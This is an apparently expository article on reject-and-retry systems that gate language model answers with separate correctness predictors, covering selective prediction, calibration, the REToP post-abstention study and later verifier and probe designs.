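# Retrying rejected language model answers with a separate correctness predictor

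## The parts of a reject-and-retry system

A reject-and-retry system checks a language model's answers before the user sees them. The language model, here called the generator, writes an answer to a question. A separate model, the correctness predictor, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, having been trained on the generator's past right and wrong answers. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system gives the user the answer. Otherwise, it tries the question again, hands it to a stronger model or a person, or returns no answer.

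Such a check is useful because language models often state factual errors in an authoritative tone, so a reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones by how they sound (Yona, Geva and Matias, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, 2026). The predictor also makes mistakes, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones, and these mistakes cause most of the design problems in these systems.

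### One question, start to finish

One trivia question in *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) is which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1930. Suppose the generator answers "Upton Sinclair", an American novelist who did not win the prize. The predictor takes the question and answer together as input and gives a score of 0.35. The gate, which consists of the predictor and a threshold of 0.6, rejects the answer because its score is below the threshold.

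In a reattempt, the generator produces another answer, perhaps "Sinclair Lewis", and the gate scores it too. If the new answer scores 0.88, the user sees it. Routing would instead send the question to a larger model or a librarian, and abstention would return "I don't know". A reattempt can still end in abstention, because the new answer may score no better than the old one.

The gate can fail in two ways here. It might give "Upton Sinclair" a score of 0.7, and the system would return the wrong answer without retrying. Or it might reject "Sinclair Lewis" on the first pass, and the system would spend money replacing a correct answer, possibly with a wrong one.

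### Selective prediction, coverage and risk

The part of the system that ends at the rejection has a standard formal description under the name selective prediction. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, write it as a pair of functions:

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "abstain" if g(x) = 0

Their "predictor" f is the model that answers question x, so it corresponds to the generator, not the correctness predictor. The selector g is the gate. It computes a confidence value and outputs 1 when that value exceeds the threshold.

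Coverage and risk describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of returned answers that are wrong. Risk excludes withheld answers, so neither number means much without the other. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by coverage, which is equivalent when every error has a loss of one.

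Each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values, and plotting these pairs as the threshold is lowered produces the risk-coverage curve. At the right end of the curve, the system answers everything, so risk equals the generator's ordinary error rate. The curve falls toward the left if the gate is useful, because it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. A gate that rejected at random would give a flat line.

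Comparing two systems at different points on their curves can easily mislead. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and just under 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model has the better gate, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair comparison uses matched coverage, which means adjusting the thresholds until both systems answer the same share of questions and then comparing their risk.

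### Reading a gate from a table of counts

Varshney and Baral use a three-stage example to illustrate why a system retries. A model that answers every question is right 70% of the time. With a gate, it answers 71% of the questions and is right on 85% of those. Retrying the remaining 29% raises coverage to 80% without a considerable drop in accuracy. For 1,000 questions, the following counts fit the gated stage.

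| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer right | 604 | 96 | 700 |
| Answer wrong | 106 | 194 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

The true-accept rate β is the share of right answers that the gate accepts, 604 of 700, or 0.86. The false-accept rate α is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 106 of 300, or 0.35. Coverage is the share of all answers that it accepts, 710 of 1,000. Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, 106 of 710, or 15%. α and risk are easy to confuse because both count the same 106 errors. Papers on verifiers, including *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), use the medical testing terms "true positive rate" for β and "false positive rate" for α.

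α and β describe the gate, while risk also depends on how often the generator is right. If p is the generator's accuracy, then, in the notation used here for a formula from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the gate accepts a share βp + α(1 − p) of answers. The wrong ones among them make up α(1 − p), and dividing the second expression by the first gives the risk.

This matters for retries because rejected questions are harder than average. In the table, the generator was right on only 96 of the 290 rejected questions, about a third. Suppose it answers all 290 again with the same success rate, and the gate keeps the same α and β. The gate then accepts about 151 of the new answers, of which 68 are wrong. That is 45% of the accepted answers, compared with 15% on the first pass. Coverage rises to 86%, but accuracy on the returned answers falls from 85% to just under 80%. Real retries may behave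 differently, since a different method may succeed more often on the hard questions and the gate's rates may shift.

The target in the illustration is stricter. Going from 710 answers to 800 while holding accuracy at 85% requires 680 right answers, so 76 of the 90 additional ones must be right. The system could also reach 800 answers by lowering the threshold and retrying nothing. If half of the 90 best-scoring rejected answers were right, accepting them would give 649 right out of 800, or 81%, without further computation. Retrying helps only to the extent that it improves on this accuracy at the same 80% coverage.

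### Ranking and calibration

α and β belong to one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the score over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Calibration is a different property: among answers that score 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers in each bin.

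A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose two right answers score 0.98 and 0.96 and two wrong ones score 0.94 and 0.92. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, yet the average score is 0.95 when only half the answers are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

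Xie and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether its own answers were correct and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.829. But the calibration error was 0.255, so the scores were off by about 25 percentage points on average. Most scores were close to 0 or 1. As a result, in a system that looked up documents whenever the score fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning spread the scores out, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. Adjusting the threshold is therefore a useful way to control how often the system looks up documents only if the scores are spread out.

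The opposite failure is a score that is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate. Yona and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.6 for every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. Because every answer gets the same score, the gate cannot use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

To choose which answers to reject, the predictor needs to rank them well by how likely they are to be correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point for image classifiers, since one can use labelled examples to find the threshold that gives a desired risk, whatever scale the scores use. Calibration becomes necessary when someone sets the threshold as a probability, for instance because the harm from a wrong answer is known. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because a strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change their calibration but not their order.

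A strict gate can reject many right answers when the predictor ranks answers imperfectly, so a second attempt must partly recover answers the system already had. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC in the literature on factual question answering mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the model still lost about 28% of its right answers, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact percentages depend on the simulated score distribution, and the AUROC range comes mainly from models' own confidence signals.

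### Where the score comes from

An uncertainty score is computed from the generator itself, without a record of which answers were right. Zhang and colleagues tested several. One is the average of the log-probabilities that the generator assigned to the words of its answer. Another, P(True), is the probability that the generator assigns to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is true. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten further answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed how widely the answers spread over the groups. All of these scores measure low confidence or disagreement, so they can miss errors that the generator makes consistently. If it gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero.

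A trained correctness predictor learns from past answers labeled right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues fitted one that is about as small as such a model can be, a logistic regression on the generator's internal activations at the end of the answer. Labels let a predictor learn that the generator tends to be wrong about certain things even when its answers show no sign of uncertainty. However, what the predictor learns is specific to the questions and generator that supplied the labels. Other predictors use only the text, and some are full language models.

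An exact checker determines whether an answer is correct instead of estimating it. For example, a proof assistant is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It accepts every valid proof of the stated theorem and rejects everything else, so for a submitted proof α is 0 and β is 1. Retrying with such a checker takes more computation but cannot add wrong answers. With a learned predictor whose α is above zero, each attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer.

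Software tests fall in between. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares program checkers of different strengths. The weakest accepts everything, the artificial ones in the middle are built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs (an α of roughly 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), and the strongest is the full set of public and private tests. In that experiment, a program counts as correct if it passes the full set. In other settings, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to include.

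### Judging an answer, or only the question

All the scores above require an answer. A system can also estimate from the question alone whether the generator is likely to succeed. If the generator seems unlikely to answer correctly, the system can send the question straight to a stronger model and save the compute of a failed attempt.

The evidence on how much accuracy this loses is mixed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before solving a problem and again after answering. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500, which is no better than chance, to 0.791. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.767 to 0.695. AUROC was higher after answering in five of the six pairings of model and subject, but only Claude's difference on mathematics was larger than the 95% confidence intervals.

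Those self-reports were untrained, and training narrows the gap. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, their method reached a macro F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the two choices, at most 1) of 0.80. The best untrained method that saw only the question reached 0.57, and a method based on agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.78.

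Even an accurate predictor that uses only the question gives the same score to two different answers to it, such as "Upton Sinclair" and "Sinclair Lewis". It can help decide where to send a question but not whether a second answer is better than the first, so a system that retries needs a predictor that takes the answer as input. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses one function for whether a question is answerable and another for confidence in a particular response. If a question is ambiguous, retrying may never produce a correct answer, however capable the generator is.

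### The reject option before language models

*SelectiveNet* (2019) traces the idea of a classifier that can decline to decide back to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the classifier should accept the more likely class only when its probability exceeds 1 − c, so c = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. Chow assumed the probabilities were known, but a practical system only has estimates of them, so the rule depends on how well those estimates are calibrated.

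Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the reject option to deep neural networks in 2017. They argued that it is often hard to quantify how bad an outcome is, such as an autopilot disengaging, so they let the user set a target risk instead. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method classified more than 78% of the test images and guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate below 1% on those. In 2019, their *SelectiveNet* trained the classifier and the rejection mechanism together.

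Both designs are also used with language models. Some systems keep the gate outside the generator, and others train the generator to say that it does not know. Zhang and colleagues found that the second approach did better mainly because it produced better answers. A strong external gate was about as good at choosing which answers to withhold. An external gate also keeps the threshold adjustable and leaves a rejected answer available for further work. In 2023, Varshney and Baral used this opportunity for further work by training an auxiliary model to reassess the generator's other candidate answers.

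## The first reattempting study and what it measured

Varshney and Baral called the task of retrying withheld questions "post-abstention". Their method with a correctness predictor is REToP, short for Re-Examining Top N Predictions. The generator in their study is an extractive question-answering model, which receives a passage and a question and picks a stretch of the passage as its answer instead of writing its own. The model gives every candidate stretch a probability, so the candidates can be ranked. REToP uses this ranking because the right answer is often on the list even when the first choice is wrong.

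### How REToP works

Training the predictor takes three steps.

1. Run the question-answering model on its own training questions and keep its ten most probable answers to each.
2. Label each of the ten right or wrong.
3. Train a binary classifier that takes the passage, the question and one candidate answer, and outputs the probability that the candidate is right.

When a new question arrives, the question-answering model answers it alone. The gate at this stage is MaxProb, an uncertainty score equal to the probability of the model's first choice. If the gate rejects the answer, the classifier scores all ten candidates, and REToP combines each score with the model's own probability:

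combined score = w × model probability + (1 − w) × predictor score

The candidate with the highest combined score becomes the new answer. The system returns it if the score exceeds the same threshold as before. Otherwise, it still abstains. Varshney and Baral tried values of w from 0.3 to 0.7 and used 0.6 for their main results, which weights the model's probability more heavily than the predictor's score.

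Suppose a passage on the 1930 Nobel Prize mentions two Sinclairs, and the model gives "Upton Sinclair" a probability of 0.45 and "Sinclair Lewis" 0.35. The gate rejects the first choice because 0.45 is below its threshold of 0.5. If the predictor then scores the two names 0.30 and 0.90, the combined scores are 0.39 and 0.57, and the system returns "Sinclair Lewis".

The formula also limits which answers REToP can accept. With w at 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, a candidate needs a model probability of at least 0.17, because a perfect predictor score adds only 0.4. At a threshold of 0.68, the minimum is 0.47. Two candidates can rarely both reach that minimum, so at high thresholds REToP can do little more than confirm the model's first choice.

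### Near misses as training examples

The wrong examples in the training set are incorrect answers to which the model gave high probability. Varshney and Baral preferred these to random stretches of the passage, which would be too easy to reject. If the Nobel passage also contains "Stockholm", a classifier can reject that answer just because the answer should be a person. Learning to do this would help little later, when most of the ten candidates will be names. To reject "Upton Sinclair", the classifier has to compare the question with the passage.

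Research on document retrieval, where models learn from relevant and irrelevant documents, supports this reasoning. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), models quickly learn to recognise randomly chosen wrong examples, which then provide only a weak learning signal. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a retrieval model learned to recognise generated wrong examples by superficial cues, and after that only wrong examples mined from real documents helped it learn. REToP's wrong examples come from the same model as the answers the predictor will later judge, so such cues are less likely.

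Near misses are also more likely to be mislabeled. The retrieval survey describes this problem for hard examples in general, where the search often turns up correct items that nobody had marked as correct. In an extractive system, the ten candidates might include both "Sinclair Lewis" and "the novelist Sinclair Lewis", and a strict comparison with the reference answer would label one of them as wrong. Varshney and Baral did not train a version with random wrong examples, so their study doesn't show how much the near misses contributed.

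### How it differs from a calibrator

Earlier question-answering systems also used trained models, called "calibrators", to predict errors. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, as its calibrator. In an appendix, Varshney and Baral list three ways REToP differs from such calibrators.

A calibrator gives each question one score and ignores the model's other candidate answers, so it can withhold an answer but not replace it. REToP scores every candidate separately. It also reads the whole passage, question and answer, while the calibrators that Varshney and Baral describe use surface features such as question length. Kamath and colleagues had found that question length and word overlap with the passage did not help. They suspected that such features mislead when the type of question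 changes, because a long question gives the model more words to match against the passage in one dataset but may contain a conjunction it cannot handle in another.

The last difference is that a calibrator must collect errors on held-out questions that the generator has not trained on, whereas REToP reuses the training questions. Reusing them saves labelled data, and keeping ten candidates per question provides wrong answers even when the first choice is right. But because the generator has already trained on those questions, its mistakes on them may not resemble its mistakes on new ones. Varshney and Baral did not compare the two sources of labels.

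### One threshold at matched coverage

The generator was BERT-mini, a language model with 11.3 million parameters. Varshney and Baral chose a small model because a strong one would have left few errors to correct. They trained it on SQuAD, a large set of reading-comprehension questions, and tested it on 10,507 other SQuAD questions and ten other datasets. When it answered every SQuAD test question, it got 34% wrong.

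At a threshold of 0.48, the results on SQuAD were as follows. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Coverage | Answers returned | Risk | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MaxProb gate alone | 69.94% | 7,349 | 21.91% | 1,610 |
| With REToP | 80.88% | 8,498 | 24.84% | 2,111 |
| MaxProb gate, threshold lowered | 80.88% | 8,498 | 25.82% | 2,194 |

REToP raised the risk by almost three percentage points. Lowering the original system's threshold to reach the same coverage raised it by 0.98 points more, which amounts to about 83 more wrong answers. Of the 1,149 additional answers, 56% were right with REToP and 49% with the lower threshold, both far below the 78% accuracy of the answers the gate had accepted at the start.

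### What happened to 3,411 withheld questions

Varshney and Baral also found that, at a threshold of 0.5, the MaxProb gate withheld answers to 3,411 SQuAD questions and REToP then answered 1,110 of them. For 924 of these, REToP returned the model's original answer with a higher score. It changed the answer for the other 186.

The original answer was right for 87 of those 186 questions and the new answer was right for 116, a net gain of 29, even though some changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

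These 29 account for only part of the improvement. At the neighbouring threshold of 0.48, REToP avoided about 83 errors compared with a lower threshold. If changed answers contributed a similar number there, they explain a little over a third of the gain. The rest came from better selection of which original answers to release.

A predictor could make that choice without any second attempt. If it served as the gate from the beginning, it would also check the 7,096 answers that MaxProb let through and REToP never examined. But the study's baseline was the MaxProb gate alone, and the study didn't test the trained predictor on the first pass. The experiment therefore shows that the predictor added useful information to the model's own probabilities, but it doesn't separate the value of retrying from the value of a better gate.

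### The total of 21.81 and the transfer results

Varshney and Baral report a "total risk improvement" of 21.81 on SQuAD. They calculated the improvement in risk at matched coverage for every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, then added the results, so the figure does not mean that risk fell by 21.81 percentage points. The average improvement is about 0.4 points per threshold, and steps of 0.01 would have roughly doubled the total without any change in the system.

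In the paper's tabulated SQuAD results, the gain was 0.25 points at a threshold of 0.2, 1.05 at 0.60 and 0.40 at 0.68. Varshney and Baral attribute the small gains at low thresholds to the difficulty of the remaining questions, which are those on which the model was least confident. High coverage may be another reason. At 0.2, REToP answered so many of the remaining questions that coverage reached 99.73%, which left almost no choice about which answers to release.

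The next table gives the totals for all eleven datasets, with two alternatives to REToP that the study also tested: a vote over paraphrased questions and a person who chooses between two answers.

| Dataset | Questions | REToP | Paraphrases | Person chooses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD (training domain) | 10,507 | 21.81 | 0.29 | 47.85 |
| TextbookQA | 1,503 | 24.23 | −6.93 | 45.18 |
| HotpotQA | 5,901 | 21.54 | 0.93 | 37.88 |
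| RelationExtraction | 2,948 | 20.42 | 21.72 | 46.65 |
| RACE | 674 | 15.10 | 16.72 | 36.26 |
| Natural Questions | 12,836 | 10.70 | 13.40 | 31.95 |
| NewsQA | 4,212 | 5.10 | 11.92 | 26.41 |
| DuoRC | 1,501 | 4.32 | −1.69 | 20.26 |
| DROP | 1,503 | 3.63 | 1.57 | 8.08 |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | 1.78 | 17.05 | 20.08 |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 0.70 | 9.50 | 17.21 |
| Sum | | 129.33 | 84.48 | 337.81 |

Neither the generator nor the predictor had trained on the ten transfer datasets. REToP's average total on them was 10.8, about half its SQuAD result. Its total was 24.23 on TextbookQA, higher than on SQuAD, but only 0.70 on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.48 on TriviaQA, REToP's risk was 62.40%, slightly worse than the 62.32% from lowering the threshold. The paper does not explain why the predictor worked so much better on some datasets than on others.

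The best transfer result, on TextbookQA, also involves few answers. The dataset has 1,503 questions, and at a threshold of 0.48 REToP improved on the lower threshold by 1.07 points, or about 11 answers. The tables contain no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the smaller datasets is due to chance.

The generator was also too inaccurate on these datasets for the gain to matter to a user. On TextbookQA, 58% of the answers were wrong after the retry at a threshold of 0.48. At 0.68 on the same dataset, the retry raised coverage from 34.07% to 37.26% and lowered risk from 50.00% to 49.64%. At every other threshold in the paper's tables, on all eleven datasets, greater coverage came with higher risk.

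### Asking the question in other words

The vote over paraphrases needs no correctness labels. Slightly rewording a question can change a question-answering model's prediction even when the meaning stays the same, so averaging over several wordings may be more reliable than using one. Varshney and Baral used a BART-large language model fine-tuned for paraphrasing to write ten versions of each withheld question. They ran the answer generator on these versions and averaged the probability of each candidate answer. The system returned the candidate with the highest average if that average exceeded the threshold.

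They also tried a more permissive version, which chose the same candidate but compared that candidate's highest probability under any wording with the threshold. Coverage rose further, but risk rose so much that there was no improvement at matched coverage.

On SQuAD, averaging over paraphrases gained almost nothing, with a total of 0.29 against 21.81 for REToP. Varshney and Baral conclude that REToP gives a higher and more consistent improvement overall, and name three datasets on which averaging did better. Their table shows six, including SearchQA, with 17.05 for averaging against 1.78 for REToP, and TriviaQA, with 9.50 against 0.70. REToP has the higher sum because it did much better on SQuAD, HotpotQA and TextbookQA. The study therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the trained predictor for questions that differ from its training data.

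The two methods mostly led to answers for different questions. Of the SQuAD questions whose answers were withheld at a threshold of 0.5, the paraphrases led to answers for 277 and REToP for 1,110, with 127 in common. Varshney and Baral suggest applying several methods in sequence, but they did not test this.

### Letting a person choose

In the third method, the system shows a person more than one answer to a withheld question. The simplest version shows the generator's top two answers to every withheld question, so coverage is always 100%. On SQuAD, the risk fell from 34.15% with no withheld questions to 28.05% at a threshold of 0.6, where a person would have to choose for about 44% of the questions.

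Varshney and Baral simulated a person choosing between the two answers, so no people took part in the experiment. They counted a question as answered correctly if either answer was right, which assumes that the person would always pick the right answer when there was one. They also assumed that the person would always pick one of the two, because recognising that neither is right would be harder than choosing between them.

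The last column of the table combines this method with REToP. The system shows two answers when REToP's score exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstains. Its total on SQuAD was 47.85, more than twice REToP's, but the comparison is unfair because the system gets two chances to be right. Varshney and Baral acknowledge this and report these results separately. The figures are more useful for estimating how often REToP returned a wrong answer when a right one was available, which happened on many questions. A better predictor could have picked the right one.

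### What carries over to current generators

The training procedure can be used with generators other than BERT-mini, as long as they can produce several candidates and there is a way to label them. The evaluation at matched coverage also applies to any generator. The size of the gain is much less likely to carry over, because a predictor's task becomes harder as the generator improves.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this using each of 15 language models as both a generator and a verifier. They prompted the verifiers to judge answers without training them on correctness labels. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so the false-accept rate α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface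 errors. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the wrong solution looked sound. BERT-mini is about 700 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

Current language models also produce candidates differently. BERT-mini can only choose from the words of the passage, and it assigns each choice a probability. A current language model can invent an answer that appears in no source, and it has to be sampled repeatedly to produce a list of candidates. Commercial models may not provide their probabilities, which removes one of the two terms in REToP's formula. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) returns to paraphrasing and estimates such a closed model's confidence from how often the most common answer appears when the question is asked in different words.

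Later work has changed both the predictor and the second attempt. REToP's predictor learns the mistakes of one question-answering system, but Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Correctness Models* that a predictor trained on the answers of eight language models outperformed separate predictors trained for each model. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote or asked the model to correct itself when an answer received a low score. Wen and colleagues consider more ways to follow an abstention, including asking the user for more information, which Varshney and Baral had proposed as future work.

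*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the closest successor, ReCoVERR, which handles questions about images. When the model has low confidence in an answer, a language model generates related questions about the image for it to answer. For example, if the model answers "two" with low confidence when asked how many colours the floor tiles have, the next question might be what the colours are. A confident answer of "red and white" supports the original answer, which the system returns once another model rates the evidence as sufficient. ReCoVERR never looks for a different answer, so it corresponds to what REToP did on the 924 SQuAD questions where it confirmed the first choice.

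With a risk limit of 20%, ReCoVERR raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, from 59.3% to 72.7% on a set of 1,075 questions, while risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. With a limit of 10%, coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, but risk was 11.3%, above the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues set all the systems to the same risk limit and did not compare them at equal coverage. Since the system without ReCoVERR was below the risk limit in both cases, a lower threshold could have produced part of the extra coverage without follow-up questions.

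## Choosing a model to predict correctness

REToP's classifier took a passage, a question and one candidate answer as input. Newer predictors differ mainly in their inputs. Some use the text of the question and answer, others use the generator's internal activations, and the simplest use a few numbers such as token probabilities. A system can also skip most of the training by prompting a general-purpose language model to judge the answer. The choice affects how much computation each check takes and determines whether the system can use a commercial generator whose internals aren't accessible.

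Most of these designs began with two papers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict whether a complete solution was correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models assess themselves. Besides P(True), they studied P(IK), for "I know", which Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues describe as predicting, before the model answers, whether it knows the answer.

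Later systems often replace the full-size verifier with a small classifier on the generator's activations. They also replace the untrained P(True) with a model trained on recorded right and wrong answers, often from other generators. P(IK) has developed into trained predictors used to choose where to send a question before it is answered.

### A language model trained on questions and answers

The most direct design is a language model fine-tuned to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. It needs only the generator's text, so it works with closed models. For each check, the predictor processes that text in one pass without generating any of its own.

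Training compares the score s for each past answer with its label c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s)

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities, so this objective rewards calibration as well as good ranking.

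Xiao and colleagues trained their Generalized Correctness Model (GCM) by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight models answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in free text averaging 198 tokens (words or parts of words). A judge model with access to the reference answers marked each response right or wrong. GCM's input contains the answering model's name, the exam question, the response, and a yes-or-no question about whether the response is correct. The score is the probability GCM assigns to "yes".

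For comparison, they trained a separate Qwen3-8B predictor for each generator. They also trained some versions that saw only the question and others that saw only the question and the chosen letter. The results below are for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the share of answers that the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Predictor | Input | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
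|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One generator | Question only | 0.704 | 0.030 | 0.735 |
| One generator | Question and letter | 0.745 | 0.023 | 0.810 |
| One generator | Question and full response | 0.792 | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| GCM | Question only | 0.720 | 0.024 | 0.781 |
| GCM | Question and letter | 0.789 | 0.034 | 0.852 |
| GCM | Question and full response | 0.820 | 0.023 | 0.890 |

The chosen letter lets the predictor use its own knowledge of the subject, and the full response adds the generator's reasoning and phrasing. Both improved the ranking considerably. Averaged over the eight generators, the GCM had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the one-generator predictors. Their calibration errors were nearly the same (0.024 and 0.026).

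Accuracy is a less useful measure when the generator is usually right. Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 0.788. The predictor trained only on Gemma's answers had a barely better accuracy of 0.796, although its AUROC was 0.811. The GCM had an accuracy of 0.836 and an AUROC of 0.865.

Part of the GCM's lead may come from more training, since it was trained on eight times as many marked answers as any one-generator predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose to 0.894 for the one-generator predictor and 0.912 for the GCM, narrowing the gap from 0.033 to 0.018.

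The GCM also worked on generators it had not seen in training. On answers from Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own answers. Its accuracy was 0.800, compared with 0.787. On Qwen3-32B the two were about equal, with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.876, though the GCM had slightly higher calibration error (0.029 against 0.022).

GCMs transferred less well to new questions than to new generators. A GCM trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Rescaling its scores using 5% of the TriviaQA answers reduced the error to 0.031. Developers who move a system to a new subject may therefore be able to keep its predictor, but they should recheck the threshold.

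Calibration also depends on the number of examples used in each training step. For a model trained to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct, the calibration error was 0.146 with one example per step, 0.025 with 16 and 0.102 with 128.

A text predictor can be much smaller than the GCM. In *Beyond Introspection*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 783 million parameters, to accept or reject answers from Llama3-8B and the closed model GPT-4. Flan-T5 reads the question, any earlier rejected attempts, the new answer and the reasoning behind it. With GPT-4, the final decisions to answer or abstain were right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% when GPT-4 criticised itself. But GPT-4 answered 86.1% of the questions correctly without any critic, so accepting every answer would have been right nearly as often.

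To discourage false accepts, Yang, Zeng and colleagues gave the "accept" class three times the weight of the "reject" class in the loss. But the weight in their printed loss depends on the true label, so this setting mainly penalises rejecting right answers. To reduce the false-accept rate α, the larger weight should go on wrong answers.

### A classifier on the generator's hidden states

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A classifier trained on hidden states, often called a probe, can predict whether the model's answer is right. The builder usually has to run the generator on their own hardware, because commercial services rarely expose hidden states. The generator computes these states anyway, so the probe adds little computation per answer.

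LiLaVe, the predictor from Piotrowski and colleagues, works as follows with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

1. The generator answers 1,000 training questions at five sampling temperatures, which control how much its answers vary. A program labels each answer by comparing its final result with the reference.
2. From each answer, LiLaVe takes the hidden states at the last 16 tokens in five layers: the last, and the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th from the end. This gives 80 hidden states per answer, all with the same label.
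3. XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees, learns to predict the label from a hidden state and its position. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
4. For a new answer, the classifier scores all 80 hidden states, and LiLaVe returns the average.

Piotrowski and colleagues chose the final tokens because those tokens gave the best predictions. The choice of layer mattered little. Gradient-boosted trees did better than logistic regression and two small neural networks.

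The table compares LiLaVe with four baselines by AUROC on five sets of mathematics problems. One baseline sums the log-probabilities of the last few tokens, another asks Llama to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and two are language models fine-tuned as verifiers. GSM8K contains school word problems, the GSM-Symbolic sets contain variations on them, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

| Problems | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Self-rating | Verifier trained on Mistral answers | Verifier trained on DeepSeek answers |
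|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

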